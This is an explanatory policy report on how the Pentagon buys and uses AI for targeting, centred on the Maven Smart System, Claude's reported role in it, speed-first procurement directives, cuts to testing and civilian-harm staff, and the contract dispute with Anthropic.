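# Military AI procurement: speed, safety and the lessons of AI-assisted targeting errors

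## How does AI help a military choose targets, and who supplies it?

Military AI procurement means armed forces buying artificial-intelligence software, much of it from commercial companies. The largest buyer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It buys AI for routine reports, logistics and targeting. Mistakes do the most harm in targeting, where the software helps staff find possible targets, sort them and present them to a commander.

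According to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the US military has used AI more in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any earlier conflict. On the first day of the war, a US missile struck a girls' school in the town of Minab, and the part AI played in the error, if any, is still in dispute. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the military chooses targets, which steps software has taken over, and which company is responsible for each part of the software.

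### One target, from database to strike

US forces work through a six-phase targeting cycle, which officers often call the kill chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JTS Student Guide*, a course text for targeting staff, lists the phases as the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. An imaginary radar station on a hill above a fishing port can serve as an example of a fixed target.

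Years before any war, an intelligence analyst opens a record for the station, with coordinates, photographs and a note of its function. The standard store of such records for US forces has been the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on target development, *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), mentions under roles and responsibilities. If war with the country becomes likely, planners put the station on a target list. Drawing on former military officials, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States has compiled one such list over decades, that US Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East) maintains it, and that military lawyers scrutinise it.

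Before anyone plans a strike, other analysts vet the entry. They check that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current, for example that the dish is still there or that the army still occupies the building. The 2016 instruction already defined a timeframe for "expedited" vetting, so a faster version of this step existed years before language models came into the process.

A military lawyer then considers whether the station is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The second question requires an estimate of the harm, which depends partly on the weapon. If fishermen's houses stand 150 metres below the station, a large bomb might bring them down, while a smaller one, dropped when the families are out, might spare both the houses and the people. Staff therefore tend to repeat this part of the cycle,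 trying a different munition, angle or time of day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) moved the analysis of capabilities and the estimation of collateral damage from the appendices into the main chapters.

The commander approves or refuses the strike and bears the responsibility. Checking should continue after approval. Albergotti's sources described a further review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, to confirm that each target is still legitimate. If reviewers notice an anomaly, they commonly send the target for closer study with computer vision, which compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and either close the file or put the target back on the list.

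Nearly every step after vetting relies on the target's record. If the record says "radar station, active", the lawyer reviews a strike on a radar station, and the harm estimate includes only the houses marked on the map. If the army left five years ago and a clinic moved in, staff can carry out each later step carefully and still approve a strike on the clinic, unless a reviewer looks at the site afresh. Stale intelligence is the usual term for information that was once correct and is still in use after the facts on the ground have changed.

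The radar station is a deliberate target, chosen and prepared in advance. A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel during the war is a dynamic target, and staff may have minutes to find it, identify it and decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, has a separate sequence of steps for dynamic targets. An older edition instead used the terms "planned targets" and "targets of opportunity", and the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) dropped "planned" and "immediate" to match allied usage.

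Dynamic targeting has to be done quickly, whereas analysts have years to check a fixed site. Albergotti adds that the military's AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets and less with static ones that analysts identified long ago. At the start of a large campaign, though, staff who have to recheck hundreds of deliberate targets in the same day or two are also short of time, however old the files are.

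### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI often confuses autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example would be a drone that circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. A decision-support system gathers or sorts information or makes recommendations, and leaves the decision to a person. This section covers decision-support software.

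Officials rely on this distinction. Lyngaas reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions." The Pentagon's 2023 directive, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", concerns the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Lyngaas found that, for the rest of the kill chain, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but does not explicitly limit where AI can be used.

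The distinction is sound but limited, because it does not account for how much a recommendation shapes the decision. If software sorts four hundred candidate sites and the commander sees the top twelve, the commander makes a real choice about those twelve, but nobody has made a choice about the other sites or considered what the records for the twelve left out.

### The Maven Smart System

The main US system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over the work and turned an image-labelling project into a platform for running operations.

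AI targeting is still based on image recognition. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled pictures pick out military objects in satellite and drone imagery. On the user's screen, a yellow box marks a possible target, and a blue outline marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone. In the example of the imaginary station, the software would spot the dish at this stage. The no-strike outline presumably appears only if someone has already recorded the clinic or school as protected.

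The next layer is data fusion, which joins many feeds into one picture. In its demonstrations, Palantir puts the number of sources at more than 150, including radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" for what Maven now shows in one (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A user can select a target on the screen and then the forces to strike it.

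Maven can also suggest targets, help staff prioritize them, identify the unit best placed to attack, and propose munitions and routes. One component is called the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender". These functions cover the cycle's capabilities analysis and part of the planning for the commander's decision. Staff officers used to do this work in several programs and on paper.

The newest component is the large language model, which is trained on text and can summarise documents, answer questions about them and draft new ones. Klare writes that users of the combined system can generate lists of targets by type (for example, radar stations or missile batteries) and rank them by strategic importance, and that after a strike they can have it review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

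Most of this detail comes from Palantir's own demonstrations and from officials speaking at its conference. These sources are good evidence of what the product is meant to do, but weaker evidence of how tired officers use it during a night watch. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the deal would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. (The Tom's Hardware headline gives $13 billion, but the article itself gives the lower figure.) In July 2025 the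 Army signed a separate framework agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion, that consolidated 75 existing contracts. All these amounts are limits on what the government may spend and do not show what it has spent.

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. Reuters saw his letter, and Newsmax carried its report in *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). A programme of record has its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, so its funding is steadier than an experiment's. With a prototype agreement, more typical of experiments, the Pentagon pays a company to build and test a product under looser rules than those for ordinary purchases. If the trial succeeds, the Pentagon can move to a production contract, and the tool can eventually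 become standard equipment.

The software has clearly spread, but it is less clear whether the paperwork met Feinberg's deadline. Eight days before the fiscal year ended, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as something the memo had directed. The article quotes James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. In the spring, Tom's Hardware gave a figure of "more than 20,000 active users", which is lower than Mazol's January figure, so the two counts probably measure different things. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that on 1 October the Marine Corps replaced a licence for selected commands with one for the whole service, including reserves.

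### What Claude did inside Maven

Claude is a language model made by Anthropic, a US AI developer. Klare dates Claude's merger with Maven to late 2024. There is good evidence that the military used Anthropic's products in operations during the Iran war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) cites Stanley, by name, on how long it would take to start moving away from the tools then used in those operations. Accounts of what Claude did in them vary a good deal.

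Albergotti describes the most modest role for Claude, in which it scans and summarises relevant documents and Maven draws on the results. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, gives a fuller account. Its unnamed sources describe analysts who organised imagery in Maven and fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One source, who had seen a demonstration by Palantir, said that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Lyngaas's sources also said that AI tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times describes the largest role for Claude, reporting that it ranks targets "semi-autonomously" and drafts a legal justification for each strike. It cites no source for this, and the other accounts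 do not mention legal drafting.

These differences matter because they put Claude at different stages of the targeting cycle. A model that summarises a file can leave out a line about a new wall or entrance, which is a serious fault, but an analyst can go back to the file. A model that ranks targets affects which files people open. If a model also drafted the legal case, the lawyer would start from a draft that was written to justify the strike. On the public evidence, summarising and some help in identifying targets are likely, ranking is plausible, and legal drafting is unconfirmed.

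Sources also disagree about when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. In late February Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes its products from defence contracts on national security grounds, and allowed six months for the change. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several said it was still part of Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A few days later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said, "It's already been replaced". *Palantir's Shyam Sankar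 says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports his claim that the change had no operational impact. Michael and Sankar both have an interest in the switch looking easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some were contractors with interests of their own.

### Who buys, who builds and who can see

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Stanley heads, is the central body on the buying side. Feinberg's letter moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to this office and made the Army responsible for future contracting with Palantir. According to Terrill, the government owns the platform and Palantir develops it.

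As the integrator, Palantir connects the government's data to other companies' models and builds the screens that officers work from. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), an interview of 11 October, Sankar was asked why Palantir had not joined a White House accord on AI controls. He answered that the accord was for companies that make AI models, "which we do not". He also said that Maven now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own machines. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* lists these models.

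Of the suppliers, the model developer is the furthest removed from targeting. In a consumer service, a developer can usually monitor how people use its model and close the accounts of those who break its rules. On a classified network, the prompts and answers stay with the customer, and users may reach the model through an integrator's software. In June, more than three months after the Minab strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether Claude had been used in it, Clubic reports. A developer in this position can set rules for the use of its model, but it may have to rely on the customer to learn whether users follow them.

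### Three meanings of "safety"

All of these parties say that they care about safety, and they often mean different things by it.

An engineer who talks about safety usually means that the system reliably does what its makers intended. For example, an image recogniser can tell a radar dish from a water tank, and a language model does not invent a paragraph. A humanitarian lawyer means protecting civilians, and judges safety by who survives the strike. An AI developer may mean limits on use, where it refuses to supply its model for certain purposes however well the model performs. Anthropic sought two such limits, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

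Any one of these can hold while another fails. In the example of the radar station that has become a clinic, the software reads the coordinates correctly and matches a suitable missile to them, and the missile lands within a metre of its aim point. The system works technically, but the strike kills the people in the clinic. Neither of Anthropic's limits applies, because a commander approved the strike, so no autonomous weapon was involved, and nobody put Americans under surveillance. A developer could win every limit that Anthropic asked for without preventing this kind of error.

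Speaking of AI in general, Sankar told CBS that the carmaker is responsible if a car is defective, but the owner is responsible for driving it into a neighbour's house. This analogy suits cases where a product plainly malfunctions or a user plainly abuses it. It doesn't fit the clinic case well, because the product passed on a false record that the customer had supplied, and the customer used the product as the maker intended.

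The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Defence officials hold that mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry have too many grey areas to argue over case by case with a private company, and that once the military buys a tool, the military's own standards and procedures govern whether and how to use it (Axios, *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). On that view, the military is responsible for protecting civilians and pays the developer for reliability, so the developer's own limits are unnecessary. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Michael then accused him of being "ok putting our nation's safety at risk", meaning the safety of the United States, whose forces would have to do without the tool.

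## Does the Pentagon put speed ahead of safety?

In their dispute with Anthropic over limits on its model, defence officials said that the military's own standards and procedures govern how it uses a tool. The strength of that argument depends on how sound those procedures are and whether the Pentagon still employs enough people to apply them.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is the greater risk. Over the previous year, his department had also made deep cuts to the office that oversees operational tests of weapons and to the specialists who work out where civilians are likely to be when a strike lands. However, a presidential order of June 2026 calls for reliable AI and standard tests, and the test office has regained some of its posts. The evidence from speeches, written orders and staffing differs somewhat, so it helps to consider each separately.

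### The strategy memorandum of January 2026

The central document is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's senior leaders and the combatant commanders to build an "AI-first" force. Two related memoranda came out the same day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes the three as a wartime-speed agenda for AI, data and innovation.

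Hegseth's November 2025 reform of defence acquisition as a whole had already made speed of delivery the main aim. Programme managers have to trade off cost, schedule and performance, and the reform put schedule first. The January memorandum applied the same priority to AI and set dates.

In the memorandum's best-known sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to assume that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the degree to which a system pursues what its makers and users intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he decided to field models that may not do quite what their users want. But he doesn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only to mean that one policy agrees with another. He may have meant that projects should go ahead before every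 office has agreed to them. The technical reading seems more natural in a document about AI models, though it isn't certain. On either reading, he gives no argument for the comparison and no estimate of either risk.

To show the new pace, Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects". Agent Network, the closest to targeting, develops AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks by themselves, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The other four projects deal with new tactics, simulation, deterrence and office work. Each project has a single accountable leader, who had six months to give users a first version and must demonstrate progress every month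 to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three of its own projects to run at the same pace.

AI developers feel this demand most directly through a rule on new models. Hegseth wants the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Under that criterion, a company that takes ten weeks to check how its new model behaves on military data does worse than a rival that skips the check. (The same memorandum orders the any-lawful-use clause into AI contracts.)

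Hegseth also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting rules, limits on data sharing and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it goes onto a military network). A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to an account published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, Hegseth said in a speech on 12 January that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" and added, "we are blowing up these barriers."

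The written order is milder than the speech. The board cannot remove any test that Congress requires, and Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to set criteria for "robust experimentation". He kept testing on paper, but he told officials to regard it as a source of delay and gave the board the power to remove much of it.

### What the memorandum measures

Most of the figures Hegseth asks for concern speed. The Chief Digital and AI Office must devise measures of "deployment velocity", roughly how fast a tool reaches its users, and of operational cycle time, roughly how long users then take to complete a task. It must also measure each system's usage and "mission impact", which will mainly determine future funding. Commands have another incentive to use AI, because the Pentagon's cost-assessment office will review the resources of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of it.

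The memorandum's public text includes no measure of error. It doesn't require anyone to report how often a tool mistakes a water tank for a radar dish, how many of the records behind its suggestions are out of date, or how many civilians a strike harmed. A classified annex may contain such measures. Inkstick, an online magazine on security policy, concludes that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That goes a little too far, since "mission impact" ought to include performance. But Hegseth doesn't define the term, and a command could satisfy it by counting the targets its staff processed.

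The hypothetical radar station that has become a clinic shows why the definition matters. Suppose a new tool lets staff turn an old file on the station into an approved strike in ten minutes instead of a day. The tool scores well on cycle time, and also on usage if officers open it every morning. If the missile destroys the building, the command will probably record an impact. Hitting a clinic does not make any of these figures worse.

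The memorandum's closest equivalent to an accuracy test is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which the Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to establish. Hegseth's concern there is political, in that he wants models without ideological tuning that would distort their answers. A model could meet that standard and still misread a satellite image.

These gaps affect what senior officials hear about, though they do not prove that engineers have stopped counting errors, since a strategy memorandum is not a test plan. A project leader who is late has to explain the delay to the deputy secretary within the month, but the published measures do not require anyone to report that the same leader's tool is wrong one time in twenty.

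### The June order on reliable AI

Five months later President Trump signed an order that deals more fully with reliability. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, he tells the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also requires that the AI they adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

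The order defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system keeps up its performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. For an image recogniser, those might include smoke or an unfamiliar style of building. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. He also foresees a test range for national security uses, if Congress pays for it, and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days. White House officials will review the test methods before they are published "where appropriate", so the public may not see all of them.

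These are real requirements, but they cover safety in the engineering sense, so software that correctly reads a false record would meet them. Trump mentions civilian harm once, as something AI can help minimise, and sets no measure of it. The assurance passage also addresses a different danger, that a supplier might switch off or alter a system troops depend on.

Readers of the order disagree about its direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Two former officials are less sure in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible-AI officer, thinks the order requires both speed and safeguards, though he adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, a former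 Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out its safeguards. The number of people the Pentagon employs to verify safeguards bears on both reservations.

### The office that oversees weapons tests

Congress requires the Pentagon to have an Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which has overseen the testing of US weapons for more than four decades. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, explains that operational testing checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specification. An image recogniser might pass a laboratory test on stored photographs but do badly with a weak data link and a tired operator. Operational tests are meant to find such problems before troops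 use the weapon in combat.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions affecting the department's ability to field the best systems rapidly. The office had 94 staff, according to Military Times (2025), and the order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). POGO adds that he also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

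A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, but also finds that it left the office with less capacity for oversight. Action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with shortcomings that nobody had documented. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

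The office has since regained some posts. GAO counts 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Over the same period, the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, and the cuts were only one of several reasons. Even so, there were almost four programmes per authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from about three before the order.

The most important finding for AI may be about the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route that the Pentagon increasingly uses. Action officers worry that the services could choose this route to avoid some operational tests, and GAO asks whether such programmes need an explicit oversight requirement. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory rules, so it has the most room to act on programmes without a statutory test requirement.

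This evidence relates only indirectly to AI targeting. GAO's figures cover ships, aircraft, satellites and ground weapons together, and they do not show whether anyone skipped a test of Maven or of a language model inside it. The services can keep testing while the central office shrinks, but they lose an outside reviewer of their results at a time when their superiors are ranking them by speed.

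### The staff who looked for civilians

The Pentagon's second group of checkers was much more closely involved in the choice of targets. In August 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, the department adopted a plan for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response and placed specialists in the combatant commands. Fadel and Bowman (2026) describe the specialists' work in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. They watched who entered and left a building to establish whether it was, for example, a military headquarters or a school. They estimated how many civilians were nearby and asked whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Some also served as a "red team", which argues against a proposed strike. Under the plan, red teaming is an independent function meant to prevent mistaken identification, and is at times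 a deliberate step in the targeting cycle.

The programme had weaknesses before anyone cut it. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that poor guidance from the steering committee and slow hiring had delayed the plan. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of its eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to eliminate or greatly reduce parts of the programme.

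ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that Hegseth then asked his commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option available, and two refused all three. The headline slightly overstates their opposition, because nine of the eleven accepted a large cut. Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned of an "increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership, however, called the programme redundant.

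The cuts to the civilian-protection programme went deeper than the option most commanders had chosen. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a reprint of ProPublica's investigation, reports that the staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time, by the start of the war with Iran. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists to function, but it had one on the day of the Minab strike. The programme's central institute, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

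| Checking body | Before | After the cuts | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office, authorised civilian posts (GAO) | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under that office's oversight (GAO) | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | |
| Civilian-harm staff, whole department (Defense One) | just under 200 | about two dozen | 70 proposed (April 2026) |
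| Civilian-harm staff, Central Command (Defense One) | 16 | 1 | |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (The Intercept) | 40 (January 2025) | 9 (end of 2025) | |

Other counts differ in detail, but all show a cut of more than three quarters. Fadel and Bowman give a starting figure of "more than 150" specialists, and Just Security, an online forum on national security law, reports that the centre was cut to seven.

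The Inspector General found that Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026. Offices had stopped work on civilian harm anyway. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, the Army had ended funding for red-team instructors, and one command had given up most of its specialists by March 2025. On testing, Hegseth's speech went further than his written order. Here, practice went further than written policy, because the instruction on civilian harm remained in force while the staff who applied it left.

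Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to comply with it. The Inspector General warned that the department might no longer be doing so. The Joint Staff replied that the department continued to meet its legal duties. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, although in April he had proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. By 31 August Hegseth had not signed the proposal, according to Fadel and Bowman. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation in September when a group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war.

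These cuts are good evidence that Hegseth gave civilian protection a low priority, but weaker evidence that he traded it for faster targeting. Officials told ProPublica that he regarded the focus on civilians as "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality", and he has complained for years that lawyers and rules restrict soldiers too much. Whatever the motive, nobody is left to ask a commander short of time to take another look at the building.

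### The Pentagon's case for moving quickly

The department has a serious argument for speed, beginning with the threat from rivals. Trump writes in the June order that competitors kept fielding AI and autonomous systems, with little regard for human oversight, while earlier administrations slowed adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) sets out Emil Michael's view that the department has long deployed too little AI. If an opponent can find and strike US forces faster than they can respond, even a perfectly tested system won't protect them if it arrives two years late.

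A rival's progress is a good reason to remove approvals that add nothing, but it does not show which approvals those are. It also makes a tool that fails in battle more dangerous. The argument for speed applies less to a campaign that the United States starts itself, because its planners choose the date and many of the fixed targets have been on file for years.

Officials also say that delay leads to deaths, and their best example is defence against drones. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against small drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system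 and use unless something material has changed. Anyone who refuses a request has to sign an explanation.

The reasoning is sound for counter-drone equipment. A drone that is about to hit a barracks will kill people if the defence is still awaiting approval, and a review that merely duplicates another service's work adds too little to justify that risk. Hegseth also makes interim approval depend on tests that point to low or manageable risk, and counts delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it "lawfully and safely". The January memorandum has no such sentence, so the newer document is more cautious, though it applies only to counter-drone equipment and doesn't change the rules for operating it. Hegseth has meanwhile announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and AI, according to Mediafax's *Pete Hegseth anunță restructurări masive în cadrul Armatei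 SUA*, a Romanian report that draws on the Associated Press.

The drone example doesn't apply to every target. If the target is a radar station that has stood on a hill for twenty years, another day of checking usually does little harm, and a mistake may kill people who have since moved in. Mobile launchers fall somewhere in between. In the January memorandum, Hegseth weighs the risk of delay once for all military AI, but his conclusion should depend on the kind of target.

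Another argument is that humans make the lethal decisions, as Hegseth told the Senate. Trump's order likewise holds commanders at every level responsible, which establishes who must answer for a strike afterwards. Commanders still have the authority to refuse a strike, but to prevent a wrong one they need to know that the record behind it is false. Red teams and civilian-harm specialists were among the people most likely to tell them, and there are fewer of these staff since the cuts.

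Hegseth's memorandum also adopts the software industry's practice of fielding early and learning from failure. He wants AI tools in operators' hands, feedback within days, and updates faster than the enemy can adapt. This works well for office software because if an AI model garbles a supply form, the clerk notices and the developer can correct the fault in the next version.

Learning of this kind depends on finding out about failures. In the clinic example, the missile lands where staff aimed it, and the first damage report may record that it destroyed a radar station. Somebody then has to find out who was inside and trace the error back to the file. The Army was building a data platform that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The DoD Inspector General found that it was on track for first use on 1 October 2025 until the Army stopped paying for it. Ending the platform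 weakened the feedback that the department needs for rapid fielding. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm, which may help the remaining staff get through their cases but cannot make up for reports that nobody has collected.

### Whether a buyer who wants reliability will pay for tests

Armed forces have practical reasons, as well as legal and moral ones, to want weapons that hit the right targets. Joint Staff and command officials told the Inspector General that misidentified targets waste munitions, take staff away from their usual duties and damage alliances. Central Command wrote in a memo quoted by Defense One that the civilian-harm work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". Even so, self-interest was not enough to protect the programme and its checks.

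The civilian-harm programme was vulnerable because different parts of the Pentagon had different priorities. Commanders bear the consequences of a bad strike, and most of them wanted to keep as much of the programme as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would allow. Hegseth and his staff, who control the budget, had other goals. Cost can hardly have been the deciding factor. Officials put the cost of all the civilian-harm work at about $80 million and the centre's annual budget at $7 million, while the ceiling on the Maven contract alone is $1.3 billion.

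Any secretary would face some of this difficulty. When a delivery is late, it is clear at once who was responsible and when it was due, but a missing test becomes apparent only if something goes wrong, perhaps years later and under another official. Test results also go out of date when the product changes. If the Pentagon replaces its language models within 30 days of each release, a three-month evaluation may describe a model that officers no longer use. Officials could test faster by requiring every new model to pass a fixed set of targeting problems before it goes into service. The June order's standard test methods could develop into a similar requirement.

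The Pentagon does pay for some checks, but outsiders have often had to insist on them. Congress requires it by law to keep an operational test office, which limited how far Hegseth could shrink that office. According to Just Security, Congress also appropriated $11.6 million for the civilian-harm programme after the Pentagon had asked to cut the programme's resources. Colby proposed restoring 70 posts after months of pressure from Congress and the commanders.

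Under the criteria that Hegseth published in January, a developer that takes an extra month to test how its model handles an outdated target file gains nothing and risks missing the 30-day mark. It has a commercial reason to do that testing only if a contract requires the results.

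## What do the contracts require of AI developers, and what happens if one refuses?

Developers limit what the military does with their models mainly through contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to remove such limits from its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused to drop two of them. Within weeks the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company, begun to remove Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public database of court cases. Two federal courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's response, with opposite results.

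### The 2025 agreements and their usage policies

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling that summer. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies Anthropic's agreement as an "other transaction", a looser kind of agreement the Pentagon uses for prototypes. Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has standard clauses and a set procedure for disputes. Other transactions fall outside it, so each side has only the protections it has negotiated.

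Much of the military's use of Claude came through other companies. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Those partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy, which lists things customers promise not to do with the model. The military version was looser than the public one. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

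Nothing in the software enforced these prohibitions. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the scoring tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic would have learned of it only from the customer, the integrator or the press.

The Pentagon accepted this arrangement for a long time. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government's record of its decision does not mention a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

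### How the any-lawful-use clause works

Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's own policy says. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman points out that this wording can cover the safeguards developers build into a model as well as their contract terms.

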